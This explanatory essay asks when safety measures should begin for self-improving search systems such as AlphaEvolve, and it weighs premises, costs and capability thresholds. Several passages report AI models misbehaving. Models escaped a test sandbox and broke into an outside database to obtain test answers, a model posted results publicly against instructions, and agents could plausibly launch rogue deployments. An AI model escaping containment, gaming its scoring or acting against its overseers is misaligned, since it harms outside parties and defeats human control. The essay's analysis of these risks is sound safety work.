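# Whether safety measures should begin when a self-improving search algorithm is first built and tested inside a company laboratory

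## What a self-improving search algorithm is, and the stages of its development

A search algorithm, as the term is used here, is a program that generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the best to generate more. It is self-improving when its output is used to make the system, or its successor, better at producing such output. The idea long predates machines that could try it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, traces it back to I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for self-rewriting programs. According to the survey, engineers now routinely build and use parts of this self-improvement loop.

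Much of that building happens inside company laboratories, and outsiders may not hear of a system until long after it first ran. This raises the question of when safety measures should begin. A company could introduce technical limits and human checks while the system is still a design, when it first builds and runs a prototype (the first working version), or when customers get access. The answer depends partly on what such a prototype does when it runs.

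### How the search works

A self-improving search algorithm repeatedly proposes candidate programs, runs them, scores them and selects among them. Suppose a firm wants to use as few trucks as possible to carry four crates of 3, 4, 6 and 7 tonnes, which arrive in that order. Each truck can carry 10 tonnes. The algorithm searches among loading rules, each written as a short program. A separate scoring program that a person wrote beforehand applies each rule to the four crates, rejects the rule if any truck is overloaded, and otherwise counts the trucks used.

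| Round | Rule | Loads (tonnes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One crate to a truck | 3 / 4 / 6 / 7 | 4 trucks |
| 1 | A: fill the current truck; open a new one when the next crate does not fit | 3+4 / 6 / 7 | 3 trucks |
| 1 | B: put everything in one truck | 20 | rejected |
| 2 | C: as A, but try every open truck before opening a new one | 3+4 / 6 / 7 | 3 trucks |
| 2 | D: as A, but load the heaviest crates first | 7 / 6+4 / 3 | 3 trucks |
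| 3 | E: C and D combined | 7+3 / 6+4 | 2 trucks |

The crates weigh 20 tonnes together, so no rule can use fewer than two trucks. Round 2 brought no gain. A search that kept only outright improvements would have discarded C and D and never reached E, which is why real systems keep a varied set of candidates, not just the current best.

Rule B lost only because someone remembered to write a weight check into the scoring program. Without that check, B would have won by using a single overloaded truck, and every later round would have built on a rule that overloads trucks. The firm's wishes enter the loop only through the scoring program, and only to the extent that someone has written them down.

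### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a system of this kind called AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, generate its proposals. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

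The user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that the search may change, and writes the scoring program. AlphaEvolve then takes an earlier program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The language model replies with an edit. The system applies the edit, runs the new program, scores it, and stores it in the database for later rounds. AlphaEvolve can search over up to hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, using thousands of samples from its language model. FunSearch, the laboratory's earlier system, could change one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples.

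Scoring a candidate can take very little computation or a great deal. For a problem about graphs, the scoring program may just check that a graph has the required property and return its size. For other problems, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on one candidate. They also tested whether building on earlier results helps, by giving the language model the same starting program every time instead of the best results so far. Performance dropped on both mathematical tasks they tried, so the gains do not come only from asking a good model many times.

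The best-documented practical result is close kin to the trucks. Google's data centres must assign computing jobs to machines, and each job needs both processor capacity and memory. A machine that has run out of memory while its processors sit idle is wasted capacity. Starting from the rule that Google already used, a search with AlphaEvolve produced a new one, which gives every suitable machine a priority:

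priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The terms c + m favour machines with plenty of room. The terms m/c + c/m are smallest when the two shares are equal, so they penalise uneven fits. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and a priority of −3. A machine with 10 processors and 10 gigabytes free has c = 0.2, m = 0.8 and a priority of −5.25. The job goes to the first machine, because placing it on the second would leave 8 processors free with only 2 gigabytes of memory.

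Engineers scored the candidates for this rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, tested the winner on recent workloads the search had not seen, and then rolled it out everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already determined can run the job, so a bad rule would have wasted capacity but would not have sent jobs to machines that could not run them.

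Another search worked on a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini. A kernel is a small, heavily used routine. The search changed how the kernel divides large matrices into tiles, without changing the mathematics. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. This implies that the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

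Google made all of these measurements itself, and its accounts differ in some details. Novikov and colleagues say the kernel search replaced several months of engineering work, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts it at weeks.

People do much of the work around the loop. The announcement says most of the mathematical experiments were set up within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and refining what to ask for before the search reliably gave valid solutions. In the truck example, this would mean discovering which weight checks they had forgotten.

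### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least three things: finding better answers to a fixed problem, improving the search procedure, and improving the underlying model for the next round of searching. The distinction matters for safety because only the last two change the system that someone may already have examined.

AlphaEvolve produces better answers. Its best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications; the standard method since 1969 needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These results do not make the next search stronger. The truck firm gets a better loading rule, but its search program stays the same.

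AlphaEvolve improves part of its search procedure as it runs, but the main loop stays as engineers wrote it. In the mathematical work, the candidates were often search programs. Each was given the best construction so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. The final results often came from a chain of such programs, in which early ones made big jumps and later ones did the fine-tuning. These programs were better procedures for problems such as packing spheres, but they did not change AlphaEvolve's own loop. Its prompts are closer to self-improvement, because the language model writes instructions for its own later prompts and the system evolves those instructions in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues switched this off, results on the matrix problem got worse.

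Dream-RSI, a more recent Google DeepMind framework, may be a fuller example of a self-improving search algorithm. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report of September 2026, the framework builds simulators from records of past searches and tries thousands of search strategies in them. That would improve the search procedure itself, though a second-hand press account is weak evidence.

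AlphaEvolve does not improve its underlying model during a run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve works with models whose training is already finished, while some rival systems adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to the problem at hand. Between runs, the faster kernel helps to train the next Gemini, which can power the next AlphaEvolve, but a 1% saving makes a model cheaper to train and does not by itself make it better.

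In 2025 Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said the feedback loop took months. They described training the next model on AlphaEvolve's achievements as a "natural next step", which they had not yet taken. Stronger claims have followed. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. That is an executive's judgement about the company's AI work as a whole, and it does not isolate AlphaEvolve's contribution.

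Pushmeet Kohli, a chief scientist at Google, speaks of "self-improving algorithms" in connection with AlphaEvolve, but most users will see less than the phrase suggests, because they mainly get better answers.

Chen and colleagues make a further distinction that applies to all three. Improvement is bounded when a fixed, external standard defines what counts as better, and open-ended when the system can also change that standard. AlphaEvolve, as its developers describe it, is bounded because the user writes the scoring program and the search does not change it. An open-ended version of the truck search could delete the weight check. Nearly all the work in the survey is bounded, which is somewhat reassuring. But Chen and colleagues concede that they can see industrial practice only through what companies publish, and the most advanced systems would be in company laboratories.

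### Five stages of development, and five kinds of safety measure

The life of such a system falls into five stages:

1. Design: engineers decide what the system will search over, which code it may change and how scoring will work. Nothing runs yet.
2. Training or first run: developers train a new model or, if they start from a finished one as AlphaEvolve's developers did, set the loop going for the first time.
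3. Internal testing: the company runs the system in order to measure what it can do.
4. Internal deployment: the company uses the system for its own practical work, which may include building further AI.
5. Release: people outside the company get access.

AlphaEvolve went through these stages less neatly than the list suggests. Alexander Novikov and Matej Balog designed and built the initial version, and two colleagues wrote the first benchmark problem for refining it. That work is undated in the announcement, but according to the announcement, the data-centre rule had been "in production for over a year" in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues attribute that rule to "an early version" of the system. So the output of an early AlphaEvolve was helping to run Google's data centres before the middle of May 2024.

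That puts internal use at least a year ahead of the public announcement. Google Cloud opened a private preview to selected customers on 9 December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*), about nineteen months after the latest date the rule could have gone into service. General availability followed on 9 July 2026, more than two years after the rule went into service. Safety measures that began only at release would not have covered any of this earlier use.

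The stages also overlap. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) says the tool has "graduated from pilot testing" to a core component of the company's infrastructure. Apparently, the company still regarded AlphaEvolve as a pilot while a rule it had produced was already assigning jobs across every data centre. Release has no single date either. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025) already lists similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve, so outsiders could run imitations of AlphaEvolve before Google's cloud customers could run the original.

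A company might take five kinds of safety measures at any of these stages. Containment sets technical limits on what a running system can reach, for example by keeping it on isolated computers or closed networks. Monitoring means watching the system while it runs, with the power to stop it. Alignment training shapes a model to pursue what its developers intend. Protection against theft keeps the code and the model's weights away from intruders and dishonest staff. Oversight consists of the people and procedures for deciding whether work may proceed and checking that everyone keeps to the conditions.

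Safety measures cannot all start at the same time. A company can appoint people to oversee a project and restrict access to its code while the system is still a design. Alignment training needs a model to train, and in a system like AlphaEvolve it can act only on the language model, since the rest of the loop is ordinary software. Engineers can prepare containment and monitoring in advance, but these have nothing to act on until something runs. Once the loop is running, each round executes code that quite possibly no person has read. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, cite a search at the payments company Klarna that went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, or close to 300 a day.

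Release also changes where that code runs. Google's cloud customers fetch each candidate from AlphaEvolve, then run and score it with their own script on machines they choose, so they become responsible for containing it.

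## The argument for starting with the laboratory prototype

A rule that AlphaEvolve had produced was running in Google's data centres for at least a year before the public heard of the system. The argument for starting with the prototype concerns what could go wrong in such a period. Nobody seems to have published it in full for self-improving search algorithms, but two texts of 2025 on advanced AI models in general supply most of the parts. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* appeared in January; METR is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) followed in April from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Put together, the argument has six premises:

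1. A powerful system exists first inside the company that builds it.
2. It can harm outsiders before release.
3. Control is easiest while there are few copies, one operator and known machines.
4. Some later harms are irreversible.
5. The laboratory can tell which prototype matters.
6. Early measures cost less than the harm they prevent.

The conclusion is that containment and oversight should begin when the laboratory first builds and runs the prototype. However, the premises only support starting no later than that. They give no reason not to start earlier, and METR itself wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

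### A powerful system exists first inside the company

A company has to build and run a system before it can release it, so the claim that the prototype comes first is nearly trivial. It matters only if a long time passes before release, or if the internal system is much more capable than anything outsiders can examine.

Stix and colleagues expect companies to have reasons to widen the gap between the systems they use internally and those they release. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable at an AI company, so a system that could do their work might earn the company more by speeding up its research than by being sold. They imagine a company expanding from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Competition is another reason for secrecy. If the first company to build human-level AI can expect to take most of the market, each release gives its rivals a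 strong tool and some idea of how far ahead it is. The best systems might therefore never be released. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only planned product is a safe system far beyond human ability, would presumably release nothing it builds before then.

AlphaEvolve saved Google's engineers some of the work on Gemini's training, which illustrates the incentive to keep a labour-saving algorithm in-house. But Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, so if the incentive played any part, it only delayed release.

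Stix and colleagues admit that they had little public evidence of how long companies keep systems internal. OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and its speech generator Voice Engine for more than a year. Meta used TestGen-LLM, which writes code for Instagram and Facebook, only in-house. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Singh (2026), in *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because*, quotes Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, who recalls staff chatting with Google's chatbot over lunch during the pandemic. These examples show that there are gaps between internal use and public release, but they are weak evidence that companies withhold systems for strategic reasons. Google held its chatbot back because it made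 mistakes and sometimes said offensive things, and Stix and colleagues attribute the Voice Engine delay to caution.

More recent gaps have often been shorter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) contrasts GPT-4's six months with the three weeks of outside testing before GPT-5's release, though OpenAI may have had GPT-5 for longer. Anthropic staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected partners, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so the gap continued for everyone else after the announcement.

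By November 2026 the prediction that companies would keep their best systems to themselves looked more plausible. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those on sale, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. In her account the motive is fear that the models are unsafe, whereas Stix and colleagues had a commercial calculation in mind. There is also reason to treat her claim with caution, because her report gives no comparable measurements and rests largely on anonymous accounts, as Portfolio's Hungarian commentary *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) points out.

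This reasoning is also hard to apply to search algorithms. Stix and colleagues limit their case to highly advanced systems with broad abilities, because small specialised ones seldom pose severe risks. AlphaEvolve is somewhere in between, since it is a specialised loop built around a general language model. The truck-loading search would be outside their concern unless a powerful model were generating its rules.

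### It can harm outsiders before release

METR objected to the practice of testing a model shortly before its public release. This timing makes sense for cars and toys, where the customer is the person most at risk. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, and METR describes three ways this could happen while the model is still internal.

Someone could steal the prototype's weights, or the methods needed to build a similar model, and a safety test before release does little to prevent either. The methods behind a search algorithm may be especially vulnerable to theft, since so much of the algorithm is ordinary software.

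Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, so testing it only after staff have begun using it is too late. METR also objects on political grounds that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

The remaining danger is that the system pursues goals nobody intended. METR gives the examples of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) sabotaging further AI research, copying its weights to outside machines, or winning over human supporters. Some of this could happen during training, before any employee uses the model for work.

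These were possibilities when METR wrote. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their apparent target was the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who compares the incident to an aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers. The comparison is apt because OpenAI's internal testing harmed another company.

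That is strong evidence for one route to harm. Transformer still describes theft and misuse by insiders as worries, without a matching incident. California has since alleged, in a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 at OpenAI showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation rather than a finding, and the total doesn't show how many of the incidents harmed anyone outside the company.

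METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides a more systematic check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

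METR acknowledges that the exercise had limits. Any company could have withdrawn silently, companies could redact their own information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central. The finding is therefore a judgement by a well-placed outsider who depended on the companies' cooperation.

The companies no longer dispute the general point. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and release.

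None of this evidence involves a system like AlphaEvolve. A prototype search algorithm could harm outsiders if its language model acted like the ones in July, if the candidate code it ran could reach other people's machines, or if it helped to build a dangerous successor. The premise is true of some prototypes, but a great many others, such as a search for truck-loading rules on a disconnected computer, could not cause harm in any of these ways.

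### Control is easiest early, and some harms are irreversible

METR notes in a footnote that a company can end the risk of customer misuse by withdrawing a model, and the risk from internal use by no longer using it. But once the model has been trained, neither step removes the risk of theft, because the weights can still be stolen. Deleting them would help only if no copy had already left the company.

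After a theft, the developer loses every advantage that makes early control easier. There is at least one more copy, someone else operates it, and nobody at the company knows where it runs. Delaney and colleagues point out that the new owner can train away the safety measures and use the model to automate their own research. OpenAI can now halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, but such an order would not reach a stolen copy.

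Delaney and colleagues also note that stealing a model a company uses internally is probably no easier than stealing one it has released, and may be harder. The case for early protection still holds, because it requires only some risk of theft before release. But the risk does not peak at the prototype stage, so a company that guarded the weights only then would be misjudging the risk.

OpenAI's experience with another internal model somewhat supports the idea that early control is easier. The model got round its restrictions and posted results publicly against researchers' instructions. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, OpenAI says it could identify the problems and pause access "because the deployment was limited and monitored". This is the developer's account of its own success, but the company probably could not have retrained the model and restored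 access as neatly if outsiders had been running their own copies.

Stix and colleagues give reasons to doubt that control is easier inside the company. An internal system may have access to large amounts of computing power, the company's code and even the systems used to train its successor. Its safeguards may be weaker than those on a product, partly because safeguards often reduce capability and partly because the company has less reputation at stake when only its own staff use the system. A prototype with few copies and a good off switch may therefore still be able to reach more critical systems than any customer's copy could. Having few copies on known machines makes control possible, but someone still has to put the controls in place, and the July escape is evidence that isolation alone may fail.

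The laboratory may not be the only operator for long. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though Google had an earlier chatbot, and open-source imitations of AlphaEvolve soon appeared. Controlling a prototype doesn't prevent other companies from developing the same idea. If several rivals are months away from the same result, safety measures at one laboratory protect outsiders from that laboratory's mistakes but do little about mistakes made elsewhere.

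### The laboratory can tell which prototype matters

Laboratories have erred in both directions. Google had a chatbot running and people enjoyed it, but Dean says the company "didn't quite appreciate" how useful such systems could be for anything other than search.

OpenAI made the opposite mistake with GPT-2, an early language model that it withheld in February 2019 as too dangerous to release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because comparable models were available by the time OpenAI released the full version in November. Anthropic had much firmer evidence when it withheld Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of vulnerabilities. Tests seem able to identify some dangerous abilities, but they missed the behaviour for which OpenAI paused its internal model in 2026. The company found that behaviour only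 through monitored use.

How often a laboratory gets this right has a large effect on what the whole policy costs.

### Early measures cost less than the harm they prevent

Take an invented example. A safety measure for one prototype costs $2 million and halves the chance of a $10 billion loss. If the chance of the loss without the measure is p, the expected saving is

½ × p × $10 billion = $5 billion × p

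The measure is worth buying if the expected loss it avoids, p × $5 billion, exceeds its $2 million cost, which requires p to be greater than 1 in 2,500. If p is 1 in 1,000, the company spends $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss avoided is only $500,000, and the measure is not worth buying on these grounds.

The threshold depends on the other numbers. If the measure removes a twentieth of the risk instead of half, p must exceed 1 in 250. Some measures would cost far more than $2 million. IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them bypassed network restrictions in September 2026. If a halt cost $200 million and halved the risk, the chance of a $10 billion loss would have to exceed 1 in 25.

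The calculation also depends on whether the laboratory can tell which prototypes are dangerous. Suppose it cannot, and one prototype in a hundred carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of the loss while the others carry none. Protecting all hundred costs $200 million, or $2 million each, but the expected saving is only $5 million, enough to cover two. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, since many projects can share one isolated computer cluster. Treating every prototype as dangerous is still affordable only if most of the measures are cheap or shared.

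The company's calculation may also differ from everyone else's. If it would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion loss, its own threshold rises to 1 in 250. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the measure would save the company an expected $500,000 and everyone combined an expected $5 million. A company that considered only its own finances would refuse the measure. If lawsuits such as California's succeed, they could shift more of the loss to the company.

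#### When nobody knows the probability

For a new kind of system, nobody has a record of past losses from which to estimate p. Suppose the staff think there is a 90% chance that p is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. The measure pays, even though the staff are 90% confident that the true chance is far below the threshold. Almost all of its value comes from the pessimistic estimate.

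The answer is therefore sensitive to the weight on the pessimistic estimate. If that weight falls from 10% to 3%, the average drops to about 1 in 3,200 and the measure is no longer justified. The threshold is about 4%. It would be hard for anyone to show that 10% is right and 3% is wrong for a system without precedent.

Without weights on the probabilities, we can only say that the measure saves between $50,000, if the probability is 1 in 100,000, and $50 million, if it is 1 in 100. A cautious decision-maker might compare the worst mistakes. Buying the measure needlessly wastes at most about $2 million, while going without it could forgo a net saving of $48 million. That favours buying, but only because someone chose 1 in 100 as the upper end. If they had chosen 1 in 2,000, the same rule would favour doing nothing. A more elaborate safety case does not solve this problem, since *Open Problems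 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases lose value when risks are ill-defined or hard to model.

#### When waiting would bring better information

A company might reasonably ask why it should pay now if it will know more in three months. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the prototype is dangerous, meaning it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the loss, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The overall chance of the loss is again 1 in 1,000. A test in three months will show whether the prototype is dangerous, and a company that waits will buy the measure only if it is.

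| Choice | Expected cost | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the measure now | $2.0 million | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Wait; no loss can occur before the test | $0.2 million | $5.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Wait; half the risk falls before the test | $0.2 million | $2.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Wait; the test misses half of dangerous prototypes | $0.1 million | $2.5 million | $2.4 million |

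Waiting is clearly better if the prototype can do no harm in the meantime and the test is perfect, because nine times out of ten the company saves its $2 million. Even with a perfect test, waiting loses its advantage if more than 36% of the risk falls within the three months. If the prototype can do no harm during those months, the test must still catch more than five out of eight dangerous prototypes for waiting to be better. A stored design easily meets the condition about harm, but a running system with internet access may not.

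The information also often comes from running the system. OpenAI learned about GPT-2 by releasing larger and larger versions over several months, so it gathered evidence while a precaution was in force. Similarly, monitoring during the 2026 trial limited the damage and revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. A company can begin with monitoring, which produces information, and postpone expensive measures until there is some evidence that it needs them.

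### Facts, values and what depends on each premise

Most of the premises are empirical, so better evidence could in principle settle them. Value judgements matter mainly in comparing costs and in deciding how much weight to give irreversible harm.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What the conclusion loses if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful system exists first inside the company | Empirical | Prototype and release nearly coincide, so choosing between them hardly matters |
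| It can harm outsiders before release | Empirical | Measures to protect outsiders can wait until release, though preparing them may take time |
| Control is easiest early | Empirical | Early measures may still prevent early harm, but later ones would work as well |
| Some later harms are irreversible | Empirical, with a value judgement about their weight | The company can correct mistakes as they appear, which makes delay less dangerous |
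| The laboratory can tell which prototype matters | Empirical | The laboratory must protect every prototype or risk missing the dangerous one |
| Early measures cost less than the harm | Both | Measures that fail the test drop out; cheaper ones may remain |

Economists could estimate what an 11-day halt would cost, but they could not settle how much a company should sacrifice to protect strangers, or whether it should plan for the average estimate or the worst plausible one. A delay also harms patients if the search algorithm would have found a medicine they needed. Whether that harm should count as much as a loss from an escaped system is a moral question.

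METR's claim that the public has a right to know what companies are building is a different kind of value judgement, since it does not depend on the $10 billion or on any probability. Someone who accepts it has a reason to want outside oversight of a powerful prototype even if the expected loss is small, though the claim alone would not justify the cost of putting the prototype on isolated computers.

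## How a laboratory would recognise the version that needs protection

A company that cannot isolate and monitor every prototype has to identify which ones need it. The rule "protect the first powerful version" is hard to apply because the first version is often not the powerful one.

### "First" and "powerful" in three cases

Take a weak prototype that later scales up. Suppose each candidate program in a search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the computer that runs it. The chance that a run of n candidates includes at least one such program is

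1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

That is about 1% for a trial run of 100 candidates, 63% for 10,000 and close to 100% for 100,000. The formula treats candidates as independent, but a real search builds on its best results, so it would find the exploit sooner if the exploit raised the score. The company has only paid for more computing. The code and the language model are unchanged, so no new version marks the point at which the search became dangerous.

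Engineers can also give an old algorithm a stronger model. In a system like AlphaEvolve, they can replace the language model and leave the rest alone. Because the model writes the candidates, this change may matter more than anything in the original prototype, even though it looks to staff like an upgrade to a familiar tool. A safety review tied to the algorithm's first run would be long out of date. Testing the new model by itself isn't enough either, because a search draws thousands of candidates from it and refines the best.

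The hardest case may be a tool that employees already use inside the company before it is announced. When Google announced its model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, thousands of its employees were already using it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that engineers used it daily for work that included designing algorithms.

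If a company realises only in the sixth month that such a tool is powerful, it can restrict the tool from then on and search the logs for earlier trouble, but it cannot protect the first run. The company may never have had an obvious occasion for a test, because the tool could have grown from ten users to a thousand and been connected to the training code without any single step looking like a launch.

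A company could solve most of this problem by re-examining a system whenever its model, computing budget, access or number of users changes substantially, regardless of its version number. It would still have to decide how capable a system must be to need protection.

### Capability thresholds

Companies usually use capability thresholds to identify the version that needs protection. These are levels of measured ability at which they commit to stronger safety measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

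| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model can fully automate AI research |

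OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High system, and appropriate security controls while it develops one. For a Critical system, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out those safeguards, and its policy was to halt further development until it had.

The self-improvement thresholds are the most relevant to a self-improving search algorithm, but they are of little help. The only specific requirement at High is security controls, which make theft harder but don't stop a running system from misbehaving. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached Critical. The first is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, which OpenAI doesn't quantify. The second, which is measurable, is that AI produces a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3,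 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this second sign a lagging indicator, and a company that waited three months to confirm the faster pace would build about three more generations in the meantime.

The framework covers some of the three cases above more clearly than others. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release, and to any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even one that only its own staff will use. The framework also covers significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. An old algorithm with a much stronger model would probably qualify. A search that merely runs a hundred times longer fits less clearly, since OpenAI's examples of a significant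 change are things like new features and released weights. A tool that spreads slowly through the company might never qualify. OpenAI can also test a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, but it promises to do so only if its forecasts already point to a severe risk. A group of the company's leaders decides unclear cases.

The bar for severe harm is also very high: death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $10 billion loss in the earlier cost example would fall well short. OpenAI has other safety measures for smaller harms, but a prototype could do a great deal of damage without being the kind of system these thresholds are meant to cover.

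Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works similarly, using thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) has separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and for automating it, and describes its own account of how harm would follow as abstract and uncertain. The company used to conduct safety case reviews only before public launches. In September 2025 it extended them to large internal deployments of systems that reach the advanced AI-research thresholds, but not to small internal trials (Google DeepMind, 2025).

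### How far development had gone when OpenAI designated Astra

The first model that OpenAI labelled Critical received the label for cybersecurity, not self-improvement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal Astra work that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began giving customers access on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

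Development of the released version was therefore nearly finished by the time of the designation. Development safeguards that started only with the formal finding would have covered just two days before the rollout. OpenAI's covered more because it acted on its doubts 25 days earlier. The framework supports acting early, since it calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. But OpenAI already had internal work on Astra to pause on 7 August, so even that date came after the prototype stage.

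OpenAI's August pause was also narrower than the April 2025 text suggests. That text required a halt to further development if there were no agreed Critical safeguards, but the pause applied only to Astra work that fell short of the new controls. This difference doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the company had written in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model got this far. But it shows that a threshold gives little advance guidance if the company hasn't decided what crossing it will require.

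A company that acts on "cannot rule out" keeps safeguards on a model until there is evidence that it is not dangerous, rather than waiting for evidence that it is. Google DeepMind did something similar when it put additional safeguards in place for Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's admission that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching several thresholds, including those for serious cyberattacks and for evading human oversight.

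This is a sensible response to imperfect tests, but it may not keep working as a way to choose which prototypes to protect. As general models improve, companies will be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in more and more of them, perhaps including the model inside every new search algorithm, and the rule would then cover almost every prototype.

### Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

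A company worried about self-improvement could check whether AI systems are doing more of its research, or whether that research is speeding up. If either is happening, the next prototype deserves more caution. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published measurements of this kind, which seem at first to conflict.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures are not an independent measure.

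A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but a share of the work is not a speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. For the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold, AI would have to take over 80% of the work and do it in no time at all. This assumes that the percentages correspond to working time and that Claude replaces work people would otherwise have done. It may also do experiments nobody would have bothered with, which could speed up progress in ways the sum leaves out.

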